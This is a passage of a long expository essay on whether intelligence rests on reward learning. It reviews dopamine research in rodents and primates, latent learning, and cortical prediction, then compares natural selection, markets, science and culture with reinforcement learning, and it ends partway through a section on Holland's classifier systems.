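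Dopamine neurons could fire as the formula predicts without causing learning, so Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested for causation in rats in 2013. They used an effect called blocking, in which a rat that already expects sugar after one cue learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it, because the sugar is no surprise. When the researchers artificially triggered the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, creating an error signal that would normally be absent, the rats learned about the second cue.

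A burst of dopamine may teach an animal how events in its world are connected, as well as what to seek. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers triggered dopamine while rats were learning which events follow which. The rats associated cues with the events that came next, including events that had no value, but the cues themselves did not gain value. This conflicts with the simplest, model-free version of the theory, in which a dopamine burst adds value to the cue that preceded it, so the cue should become attractive in itself.

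### Many errors at once

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found that dopamine neurons in mice reflect different expectations of reward, contrary to the textbook theory that they all signal the same reward prediction error. They examined neurons from the ventral tegmental area of mice that received drops of liquid in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in unpredictable order. For each neuron, they found the drop size that neither raised nor lowered its firing. That size would have been the same for every neuron if they had all shared one expectation, but it varied consistently from neuron to neuron.

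A small change to the learning rule can produce this result. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and one neuron's estimate moves three times as far after a good surprise as after a bad one of the same size. Its estimate settles at 7.5, where the upward moves (3 × 2.5) balance the downward moves (1 × 7.5). A neuron with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and an unbiased one settles at 5, the average. A reward of 5 is then a bad surprise for the first neuron and a good one for the second. Together, such neurons carry information about the whole range of possible rewards, not just the average. Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, reported a similar code in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates.

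Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained mice with four odors, each followed by water after a different delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Their 2023 preprint reported an average discount factor of 0.56 per second across 50 neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At that average, water one second away is worth 56% as much as water now. For 43 of the neurons, which were also recorded while the mice moved down a virtual corridor, the discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that discounting depends partly on the neuron and not only on the task.

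A brain whose neurons have different discount factors can separate the size of a reward from its delay. A neuron with a factor of 0.5 assigns a value of 0.5 to both a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 2 after two seconds. A neuron with a factor of 0.9 assigns them values of 0.9 and 1.62. The ratio of the second neuron's value to the first's depends only on the delay, and is 1.8 for one second and 3.24 for two. Masset and colleagues also simulated a maze in which one choice required a long time horizon and another a short one. An agent with a single discount factor chose correctly at most 83% of the time, while an agent with two reached 94%.

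In rats, this variety follows the layout of the striatum. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals reflected the longest time horizons for reward in the lower striatum and the shortest in its upper outer part.

These findings complicate the theory but do not overturn it, since every neuron still signals an error about reward. They also do not settle whether one number can express everything an animal cares about, because the mice worked for a single kind of reward and the neurons differed in how they estimated it.

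### A teaching signal that ignores reward

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger departure. Mice heard a cloud of mostly low or mostly high tones, which indicated whether to go to the left or right port for a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral (lower) part, it behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail, at the back, it accompanied movements towards the opposite side of the body and hardly changed with the reward.

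The tail signal appears to be an action prediction error:

action error = action taken − how strongly the brain had predicted it

If a mouse goes left at a high tone, and its brain had predicted that action with a strength of 0.2, the error is 0.8. Once the action is routine and the prediction has risen to 0.9, the error is only 0.1. The signal did shrink as the mice learned, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar tone with white noise, even though the movement was the same. Rewards that were bigger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal.

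Greenstreet and colleagues then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum just as the mice made a choice. Over the session, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice when they heard the same sound. The stimulation strengthened this habit without acting as a reward, since the mice showed no preference for a place where they received it.

A habit system that strengthens whatever the mouse does cannot learn the task alone, because the mouse at first goes left and right at random and the system strengthens both. In the researchers' computer model, only the reward system could learn by itself, but learning was fastest when the two worked together. In the mice, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made no difference early in training, but its effect grew steadily once they were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. Reward had started the behaviour,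 and repetition then took over. In primates, associations in the corresponding region last more than 100 days without further reward.

### Looking back from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reject the prediction-error theory even for the nucleus accumbens, where its support had been strongest. They propose that animals learn mainly by searching their memory for what came before an important event, rather than by predicting what will follow a cue.

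Suppose that an animal hears a bell 100 times and finds food 20 times, always just after a bell. Looking forward, the bell leads to food 20% of the time. Looking back, a bell preceded 100% of the meals. The animal can turn the second figure into the first by Bayes' rule:

chance of food after a bell = chance of a bell before food × meals ÷ bells = 1.00 × 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20

Looking back saves work because the animal has to learn only at the 20 meals, not at every bell or other sound that might have predicted food. In this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. A cue can become such an event once the animal learns that the cue causes food.

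The two theories agree about most of the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on mice in which they differ. Four of them give the flavor:

| What the researchers did | Prediction-error theory | Looking-back theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave inexperienced mice sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average | Response to sugar falls slightly | Response to sugar grows | It grew in every mouse |
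| Lengthened the wait between cue and sugar from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little change | No significant change |
| Stopped giving sugar after the cue | Response to the cue falls to zero as the mice stop licking | Response persists | It persisted long after the licking stopped |
| Suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the sugar | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

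The first result is hard for the older theory to explain. Under that theory, a completely unexpected reward should produce the largest possible error, so the response should not grow afterward. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably did not have to learn to like sugar.

The tests are not decisive, though, because the prediction-error theory's predictions depend on how the animal divides time into situations, and Jeong and colleagues accept that some unusual division might fit their data. The evidence also conflicts on whether the error moves back from the food to the cue over several trials, as it did in the example of the tone and the food. Amo and colleagues reported such a shift in mice in 2022, but Jeong and colleagues looked for it and did not find it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* answers the critics by arguing from anatomy that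 the circuit itself carries out the calculation, whatever the animals' behaviour suggests.

A result from 2026 favors the looking-back theory. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that, across many conditions, mice learned from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. If one group gets a cue and a reward every minute and another every ten minutes, the first gets 60 pairings in an hour and the second gets 6. But the second group learns ten times as much from each pairing, so both groups learn about the same amount in the hour. Under standard reward-learning methods, the first group would learn more because it has more experiences to learn from.

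The rival theory is closer to Hibbard's than the standard one is. Hibbard held that good credit assignment requires tracing effects back to their causes, and in Jeong and colleagues' theory, reward triggers this tracing. But the animal then stores a map of causes, which it can in principle extend to events that carry no reward.

### Rats that learn a maze for nothing

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment on whether animals learn without reward. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days, but found it every day from the eleventh on. On the twelfth day its errors fell sharply, to about the level of the rats that had found food all along.

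A learner that moves its value estimates back one junction per run could not have done this. The first meal would raise its estimate only for the last junction, and it would need about 14 runs to update the estimate at the entrance. A learner that remembers its route could credit all the junctions at once, but it would also credit the wrong turns. The natural explanation is that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food, and that the food gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

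Critics replied that the unfed rats did have rewards, since the experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end, and rats may enjoy exploring. These rewards could explain why the rats walked through the maze and even why they improved a little, but not how they learned the route so well before it had brought them more reward than the others.

Sensory preconditioning tests the same ability with less room for such rewards. A rat first hears two neutral sounds in sequence, without reward. It then learns that the second sound brings food. When it later hears the first sound alone, it looks for food, although food never followed that sound. A model-free learner would give the first sound a value of zero. The rat has to combine "the first sound leads to the second" with "the second leads to food", and it learned the first link before either sound had any value.

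Dopamine may take part even in that stage. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats during this procedure. It followed errors in predicting the neutral cues during the first stage and errors in predicting reward later. In mice, Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that new but meaningless cues also release dopamine, and that the response fades as the cues repeat. (Latent inhibition is the slowness of animals to learn about a cue that they have often met with no result.)

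So evidence that learning uses dopamine doesn't necessarily show that it uses reward. If dopamine can also signal that one neutral sound failed to follow another, part of the dopamine system looks more like a general detector of wrong predictions, including those about food.

### Mice without dopamine

Richard Palmiter's group at the University of Washington bred mice that cannot make dopamine. The mice look normal at birth, but after a few weeks they hardly move or eat, and they starve unless they receive L-DOPA, a drug that the body turns into dopamine. Each dose works for several hours.

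In 2005 Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues trained mice without dopamine in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. These mice rarely set out for anything, so the researchers gave some of them caffeine to get them moving. When L-DOPA later restored their dopamine, the mice that had been given caffeine showed that they had learned where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice can like a reward and learn about it without dopamine, but need dopamine to go after it.

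The conclusion does not hold for every kind of learning. In 2014 Martin Darvas, Palmiter and colleagues found that mice with only a small fraction of the normal dopamine in the striatum were very poor at learning to approach food when a cue signaled it. The mice improved when L-DOPA restored their dopamine. This result fits the standard account better, since the mice had to link a response to a cue rather than remember a place.

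Palmiter's mice still received food, so those experiments show what animals can learn without dopamine, not what they can learn without reward. Tolman and Honzik's rats had normal dopamine but no food. Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that animals learn everything they know through a dopamine signal about reward. The mouse experiments also show that dopamine is needed for more than learning, since a mouse without it can know where the food is and still starve.

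### Prediction in the cortex

Much of an animal's knowledge of its surroundings depends on the cortex. Jeffrey Gavornik and Mark Bear showed in 2014 that even the mouse's primary visual cortex learns sequences. Over several days, mice watched the same striped patterns appear in a fixed order, with no task or reward. Their visual cortex came to respond more strongly to that sequence than to the same patterns in a different order or with different timing. When the researchers left out one pattern, the cortex still responded somewhat as if the pattern had appeared.

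Gavornik and Bear showed that the cortex learns to expect what usually comes next. This resembles training a program to predict the next frame of a film, but it doesn't show that the cortex runs the same algorithm, because several learning rules could produce such expectations.

In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the brain's main learning systems differ in the kind of information that teaches them:

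| Part of the brain | Kind of learning | What teaches it | Example in catching a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | Supervised | An error for each movement, which fibres from the brainstem deliver | Correcting the reach of the arm |
| Basal ganglia | Reinforcement | Reward prediction errors, which dopamine delivers | Choosing to catch the ball or to duck |
| Cortex | Unsupervised | Regularities in its own input | Recognising the ball and its path |

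In Doya's scheme, the parts of the brain depend on each other. The cortex supplies a compact description of the situation, the cerebellum can predict the result of a movement, and the basal ganglia evaluate the predicted result. Reinforcement learning from raw light and sound would be far slower, because the learner would have to use the same rare rewards to learn both what a ball is and whether to catch one.

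The division now looks too neat, though it still describes reasonably well what mainly drives each part. Greenstreet and colleagues found a teaching signal in the basal ganglia that does not depend on reward, and Muller and colleagues found a code for reward in the cortex. Dopamine fibres also reach parts of the cortex directly.

### Why perception should not learn from reward

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that brains would have to be divided in some such way. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, he imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns from a single signal. Whenever something very bad happens, the learning rule changes every synapse to make the bad signal less likely in similar situations.

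Ned is camping in the Australian outback when he wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule now makes him less inclined to camp in the outback, which is sensible. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, which is unwise, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape of that kind as a spider. All three changes would make the alarm rarer, but the third would do so by making Ned worse at spotting spiders.

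The example works because the alarm comes from Ned's own perception. If only a bite could trigger the bad signal, misreading the shape would lead to more bites, and the learning rule would eventually favor accurate sight. Reward also shapes perception in programs that learn video games from the screen, but their perception does not become wishful, because the game computes the score and the program cannot change it by seeing things differently. An animal can't safely wait for the bite, so its brain has to raise the alarm based on what it perceives, and any part that learned to reduce the alarm could do so by distorting the evidence.

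Byrnes borrows a distinction from Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, between an "instrumental" system, which learns to get reward, and an "epistemic" one, which must not learn to do so. He thinks early sensory processing learns purely by prediction. In his account, the brainstem and hypothalamus, which compute much of the reward, hardly learn at all, since they could otherwise learn to give reward for no reason. People notice the resulting conflicts in themselves. For example, Byrnes knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but his brainstem still triggers alarm and he turns back.

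Even the brain systems that learn from reward may need more than one reward signal. A young songbird has to learn to sing well, so better singing should bring more reward. But it also has to decide how long to practise, and the worse it sings, the more rewarding practice should be. Byrnes proposes sending one signal to the circuit that controls the notes and a different one to the circuit that decides whether to practise or look for food. He says evolution found the same solution.

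His claim that reward has no direct part in early sensory learning is probably too strong. In 2001 Shaowen Bao and colleagues played rats a tone while stimulating their dopamine neurons, which signal reward, and the region of auditory cortex that responded to the tone grew. Nothing suggests that the rats started to hear the tone when it wasn't there, as they would in wishful perception. Reward can safely influence what a perceptual system attends to, as long as it does not determine the system's conclusions about what is there.

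Byrnes expects the reply that a brain with all these parts is still a reinforcement learner, only a sophisticated one. He doesn't object to that description, but he doesn't think it is what "reward is enough" suggests to a reader. Hibbard's broad sense of reinforcement learning would also cover such a brain.

### What would remain without reward

Evidence from rats and mice suggests that an animal with its senses and curiosity intact would still learn which sights and sounds follow one another, and how its surroundings fit together, even if it never received food, pain, warmth or company as a signal to learn from. It could also improve its movements, if Doya is right that the cerebellum learns from errors in the movements themselves. It would keep its reflexes and other innate behaviour.

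A brain without reward would not learn which of its possible actions to prefer. The evidence for reward is strongest for this kind of learning, and includes the dopamine bursts in Schultz's monkeys and the failure of Greenstreet's habit system to learn a simple choice alone. Habits and skills need reward to get started, but much less of it afterwards. The role of reward is harder to judge in people than in mice, because people also learn what to do by copying and instruction.

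Reward also influences knowledge indirectly. A hungry rat explores where food might be, and it learns most about the places it visits. If Jeong and colleagues are right, reward even determines which events an animal tries to explain. The evidence therefore strongly supports Hibbard's claim about natural intelligence as an account of how animals choose, and partly supports it as an account of what they pay attention to. The claim is mostly wrong about how animals learn what is true, at least if reinforcement means learning from reward.

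## Natural selection as a form of reinforcement

A brain that learns from reward has to treat some things as rewarding before it has learned anything. Babies, for example, like sweet tastes from birth. Hibbard traced these innate rewards to evolution. He also held that evolution is itself reinforcement learning, because survival and reproduction reinforce the mutations that lead to them. These claims are independent, since evolution could have given animals their rewards without working by reward itself.

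### Skinner's three levels

The comparison between evolution and learning is older than Hibbard's work. B. F. Skinner gave a well-known version in *Selection by Consequences* (1981), which describes three levels at which past results shape behavior. In natural selection, organisms with useful traits leave more offspring. In operant conditioning, an individual repeats actions that had good results. In cultural evolution, practices last if they help a group solve its problems.

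Skinner considered operant conditioning a product of natural selection. Inherited behaviour works well only in conditions like those in which it evolved, while an animal that learns from results can cope with new ones. If a species eats a certain food because its ancestors survived by eating it, the food doesn't need to be rewarding. Once food is rewarding, animals can learn new ways of getting it. People learned to grow and cook food, but they also learn to eat food that is bad for them.

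Skinner thought that selection made purpose unnecessary as an explanation. A species has eyes because ancestors that saw better left more offspring. In the same way, he thought, a rat presses a lever because pressing brought food before, not because of the food to come. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, gives pigeon breeding as a case between natural selection and reinforcement. Darwin believed that whoever first chose to breed from a pigeon with a slightly larger tail never imagined the fantail pigeons that would descend from it.

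The argument is stronger for eyes and pigeons than for rats. In sensory preconditioning, a rat looks for food after hearing a sound that has never been followed by food, so earlier rewards for that response can't explain the behavior. The rat seems to act on a prediction, which a population of beetles cannot do.

Skinner himself warned against inferring a common process from similar behaviour. An animal may defend its territory because its ancestors survived by doing so, or because it has learned that it gets more food that way. "The structural similarity does not attest to a common generative principle," he wrote. A better test for a common process is to compare the rules by which populations and learners change.

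### The replicator equation

The replicator equation describes how the make-up of a population changes when some variants reproduce faster than others:

growth of a variant's share = share × (fitness − average fitness)

Fitness here means how fast a variant reproduces. If the population reproduces in separate generations, and fitness is the average number of offspring, the corresponding rule is:

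new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose 1% of the beetles in a large population carry a mutation that gives them 10% more offspring than the others. Their fitness is 1.1, the others' is 1, and the average is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001. In the next generation the mutation's share is 0.01 × 1.1 ÷ 1.001, or about 1.1%.

The ratio of carriers to other beetles starts at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies it by 1.1. For carriers to make up 99% of the population, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. Since 1.1<sup>96</sup> is about 9,412 and 1.1<sup>97</sup> is about 10,354, this takes 97 generations.

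| Generation | Carriers per non-carrier | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 24 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 48 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 72 | 9.7 | 91% |
| 97 | 105 | 99% |

The mutation spreads slowly at first because few beetles carry it, and slowly again at the end because few beetles lack it.

### From selection to learning

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a rule for learning from payoffs. An agent picks actions at random according to a set of probabilities. When an action with probability p earns a payoff u between 0 and 1, the agent raises that action's probability by α × u × (1 − p), where α is a step size. It lowers every other action's probability by α × u times its current value, so the total stays at 1.

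Suppose a rat has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.8 and the right one 0.4. The rat starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, and α is 0.1. If it presses left, the probability of left rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. If it presses right, the probability of right rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the probability of left falls by 0.02. The two presses are equally likely, so on average the probability of left rises by 0.01.

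The same calculation works for any payoffs. If left pays a, right pays b, and p is the probability of left:

expected change in p = p × αa(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αbp = αp(1 − p)(a − b)

The average payoff is pa + (1 − p)b, so a minus the average payoff equals (1 − p)(a − b). Substituting this gives:

expected change in p = α × p × (a − average payoff)

This is the replicator equation, with the probability of an action in place of a variant's share and payoff in place of fitness. Under Cross's rule, any payoff strengthens the action that earned it, so each time the rat presses the worse lever, it becomes more likely to press it again. Similarly, less fit beetles still reproduce, and their share of the population shrinks only because the others reproduce faster.

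The expected change alone does not show that an actual learner will follow the equation. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that it will in the limit of very small steps. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states this result for any fixed stretch of time, but it does not hold indefinitely.

Luck matters when the steps are larger. A Cross learner stops changing once an action's probability reaches 0 or 1, as *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out. If α were 1, the rat would have about a 22% chance of pressing the right lever every time and never finding out that the left one gives twice the reward. Useful mutations can also disappear by chance. In a standard model, a single new mutant with a 10% advantage has about an 18% chance of founding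 a lasting line. The figure of 97 generations assumes a population so large that such luck averages out.

*A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) showed that several learning algorithms besides Cross's rule contain the replicator equation as a building block. It also compared the equation with gradient ascent, which changes an agent's action probabilities in whatever direction raises its expected reward fastest. Both methods compare an action's payoff with the average, but the replicator equation also multiplies the change by how often the agent takes the action. An action with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however good it would be. A learner needs exploration to try such actions, just as evolution needs mutations to supply new variants.

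The equation does not guarantee that the population as a whole does better. Garrido-Merchán gives the standard example of animals that compete for food worth 2. Two "doves" share the food and get 1 each. A "hawk" that meets a dove takes all of it. Two hawks fight, and after the cost of injuries each gets −1 on average. In a population of doves, hawks do better, so they spread until half the animals are hawks and the average payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, note that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the shares of each strategy can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. Reinforcing whatever does better than average is therefore different from maximising a fixed total.

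### How much the equation proves

Hibbard's comparison between mutations and reinforced behaviour thus has an exact mathematical basis, but only for a very simple kind of learner. Cross's agent faces the same choice repeatedly, receives each reward immediately and makes no value estimates. The replicator equation therefore leaves out credit assignment and the world model, the two parts Hibbard's explanation of intelligence depended on.

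The same equation also describes Bayesian reasoning, which Yudkowsky considered more fundamental than reinforcement. Bayes' rule for updating a hypothesis is:

new probability = old probability × chance it gave to what happened ÷ average chance

This is the same rule as for the beetles, with a hypothesis in place of a variant and successful prediction in place of fitness. If a hypothesis starts at 1% probability and assigns each new observation 1.1 times the probability that its only rival does, it reaches 99% after 97 observations. If the shared equation makes evolution a reinforcement learner, it also makes evolution a Bayesian reasoner, so the equation can't show which kind of learning is more basic.

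### Where the analogy fails

Natural selection assigns credit to whole organisms. Whether a gazelle that runs fast but sees poorly lives or dies, the outcome doesn't show which trait was responsible. Sexual reproduction partly solves this by combining the same gene with different genes in many bodies, so its average effect shows over generations. A reward learner can assign credit far more precisely. In the standard account, a burst of dopamine strengthens only the synapses that were active just before it.

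No individual learns anything in the process, either. The rat that follows Cross's rule changes its own behaviour after every press, whereas a beetle keeps the same genes all its life and only the mix of beetles in the population changes. The population could be called the learner, although it does not choose actions or take in information about their results.

The beetles also receive no reward signal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that evolution has no objective or error signal, only a minimal criterion of living long enough to reproduce. The paper is right about the missing signal, but the minimal criterion doesn't account for differences in how many offspring the survivors leave. If every beetle in the example survives to breed, the mutation still spreads because its carriers leave more offspring.

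Finally, natural selection cannot favor a mutation for its future benefits. Suppose one mutation lowers fitness by 5% on its own but raises it by 20% in combination with a second. If 1% of a large population carries the first mutation, selection cuts its share to about 0.4% in 20 generations. The combination can spread only if the second mutation arises while some carriers remain. A learner with value estimates can accept an early loss for a larger later reward. If the first step gives a reward of −0.05, the next gives 0.20 and the discount factor is 0.9, the return is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.13, so the learner takes the first step.

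A partial exception is that selection can favour animals that grow for years before breeding, because it acts on the results of a whole life. This involves no prediction, since their genes spread only after the animals that waited have left more offspring.

Hamidi and Deacon add that selection can't explain agency, because it works only on things that already maintain and copy themselves. They think a theory of agency has to begin with the physics of how the first living things maintained themselves. Their argument matters for Hibbard's claim because reinforcement learning in the narrow sense needs an agent with a policy, and an evolving population isn't such an agent.

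### How evolution can learn without foresight

In 2016 the biologists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution keeps good variants and can also become better at producing them. Mutations occur without regard to what would be useful, but their effects depend on how an organism develops, and development itself evolves.

A species may live through many changes in its surroundings, where sometimes long limbs are useful and sometimes short ones, but the front and back legs always have to match. Selection will favour genetic links that make the legs grow together. A single mutation can later lengthen all four legs at once, so fewer mutations produce a lopsided animal. Watson and Szathmáry compare this to a neural network that learns which features occur together and applies the pattern to new cases.

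Their argument rests largely on mathematical parallels and computer simulations. It weakens the objection that variation is completely blind, but it doesn't show that evolution has foresight, because the useful bias in variation comes from past environments and can mislead when the pattern changes. It also makes evolution look less like a pure reward learner, because the developmental links capture which traits belong together, much as an animal's cortex learns which sights follow one another.

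Selection of this kind may also operate within a single lifetime. Immune cells carry receptors built partly at random, and the cells whose receptors match an infection multiply. Hamidi and Deacon discuss theories in which patterns of brain activity compete and copy themselves in a similar way, but they admit that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

### Evolution as a designer of rewards

Hibbard had better support for the claim that evolution gave animals their rewards. In June 2006 he quoted Baum as saying that evolution produces "essentially reinforcement learners with an innate, programmed-in reward system". Baum's examples included avoiding pain, eating when hungry, and wanting a parent's approval.

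In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman showed in a simulation how this could happen. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each had two neural networks. The first scored how good the creature's situation was, and genes fixed this network for life. The second chose actions. Genes set only its starting point, and the creature then learned to repeat actions that were followed by a higher score.

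Ackley and Littman let evolution determine what the creatures valued. Those born with misleading scores tended to starve or get eaten, so better scores spread. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longer than those that could do only one. In one long run of the simulation, creatures were eventually born with good feeding behaviour, and the genes that made food rewarding then mattered less. This fits Skinner's remark that food doesn't need to be rewarding for a species that eats it by instinct.

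The best reward for a learner may differ from fitness. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto defined a good reward function as one that leads a learner to high fitness over its lifetime, and searched for such functions by computer. In one test, a creature's fitness depended only on how much of the time it was not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best rewards they found penalised thirst as well as hunger.

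A penalty for thirst helps because a creature has only a short life in which to learn. If it gets reward only for eating, it has to happen to drink first and then work out that drinking helped it get the meal. With the penalty, it learns to drink straight away. Evolution can do part of the credit assignment in advance by making the early steps rewarding in themselves.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) let rewards change faster. His simulated creatures inherited reward functions that their mothers had adjusted through experience. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that had initially been rewarding, without outside intervention. Natural selection alone would not work this way, since parents' genes do not normally pass on what the parents have learned.

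These rewards are stand-ins for fitness, and pursuing them can fail to increase it. People enjoy sex even when they use contraception, though the genes behind that enjoyment spread through reproduction. This is a problem for Hibbard's broad use of "reinforcement". If evolution is a reinforcement learner whose reinforcement values are survival and reproduction, it has produced intelligent creatures that often pursue other things. Hibbard could answer that he wanted to set an AI's rewards directly, as evolution set ours, rather than evolve an AI by selection. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on treating evolution and learning as different processes.

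### What fits into a genome

Evolution also supplies much of the brain's structure. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals depend more on innate abilities than AI researchers tend to assume. But the human genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain.

Zador compares the information needed to specify the brain's wiring with the information in the genome. The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Specifying which of the 10<sup>11</sup> neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so the whole wiring diagram would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits.

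| | Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | About 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Synapses | About 7,000 | About 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Bits for a full wiring diagram | About 63,000 | About 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Bits in the genome | About 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | About 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> |

The worm's genome could hold its wiring diagram thousands of times over. The human brain's wiring diagram is about 600,000 times too big for the human genome, even if the genome contained nothing else. Zador concluded that the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of neuron connect to which. He thought this limit might help, because rules that short have to capture something general.

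A reward function is also compact. A few genes can make sugar on the tongue trigger a reward signal, and the animal can then learn which plants are sweet. A genetic list of every sweet plant would be longer and would go out of date. This compactness helps explain why evolution would favour reward, but it is equally a reason to favour other kinds of learning. A rule that strengthens connections when they help predict the next sight or sound is just as short, and it does not have to specify what is good.

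### What the origin of reward learners shows

Insects, octopuses and mammals all learn from reward, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago. Either that ancestor learned from reward and all three lines kept the ability, or the ability evolved more than once. Both possibilities suggest that learning from reward is very useful to an animal that has to move around and choose what to do.

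The built-in rewards that animals evolved do not show that intelligence needs reinforcement learning. In evolution, there was no way to write down a goal or state in advance what each animal would meet, and a parent's genes could not pass on what the parent had learned. A few built-in rewards are a good solution under those conditions. An engineer can avoid those conditions by specifying a goal in a program, supplying a million worked examples, or copying a trained network in full.

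In Hibbard's broad sense, evolution is an example of reinforcement producing intelligence, because selection was involved from the start. In the narrow sense, it is closer to a counterexample, because natural selection produced eyes, spiders' webs and eventually human brains without a reward signal to guide it. The process took billions of years and an enormous number of deaths, so it does not show that doing without reward is practical.

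## Markets, science and culture as learning systems

People today have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago, but they can make vaccines and aeroplanes. Whatever produced the difference worked far faster than natural selection. Three social processes probably contributed: customers keep some firms in business and let others fail, scientists keep some theories and drop others after experiments, and people take up the customs of neighbours who do well. Hibbard counted science as reinforcement learning, and the other two would also fit his broad sense of the term.

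| | Firms | Theories | Customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Products, prices and ways of working | Explanations of the same facts | Recipes, tools and rules of conduct |
| What counts as reward | Profit | Agreement with experiment | The success of people who follow the custom |
| How credit reaches its cause | The whole firm survives or closes | Scientists test one assumption at a time, if they can | People copy those who do well |
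| Where this breaks down | Lucky firms survive, and good methods disappear with badly run firms | A failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong | People copy useless habits along with useful ones |

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profit would select well-adapted firms even if no manager knew how to maximise it. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. Alchian added that a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the maximum, and that it may make that profit by luck.

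Unlike a beetle, a firm gets regular feedback on its performance. A manager who tries a new price and keeps it because profits rose is learning from reward in the narrow sense. If the manager ignores the accounts and the firm closes, the market has selected against the firm without anyone in it learning.

Theories are harder to judge one at a time. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet and searched for it for decades. This time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

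Science also differs from reward learning because an experiment or observation can reveal the right answer, not just a score. For example, an astronomer who has predicted a planet's position can use a telescope to see where it is. Scientists receive rewards, such as jobs and prizes, but these go to people rather than theories, and a striking result can earn them even if it is false.

Customs have a similar problem with credit. The chemist and writer Primo Levi described a varnish recipe that called for slices of onion in the boiling oil. Varnish-makers had once used onion to judge the temperature, by watching whether it fried. Their successors had thermometers but kept adding the onion, since the varnish was good and nobody had a reason to drop it.

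### Rules that pay each other

In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland proposed a way to divide credit among the parts of a program. His "classifier systems" consist of many if-then rules, each with a strength that works like a bank balance. When a rule's condition holds, it bids a fixed fraction of its strength for the chance to act. If it wins, it pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it and set up its opportunity. The last rule in the chain receives the outside reward. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after a line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

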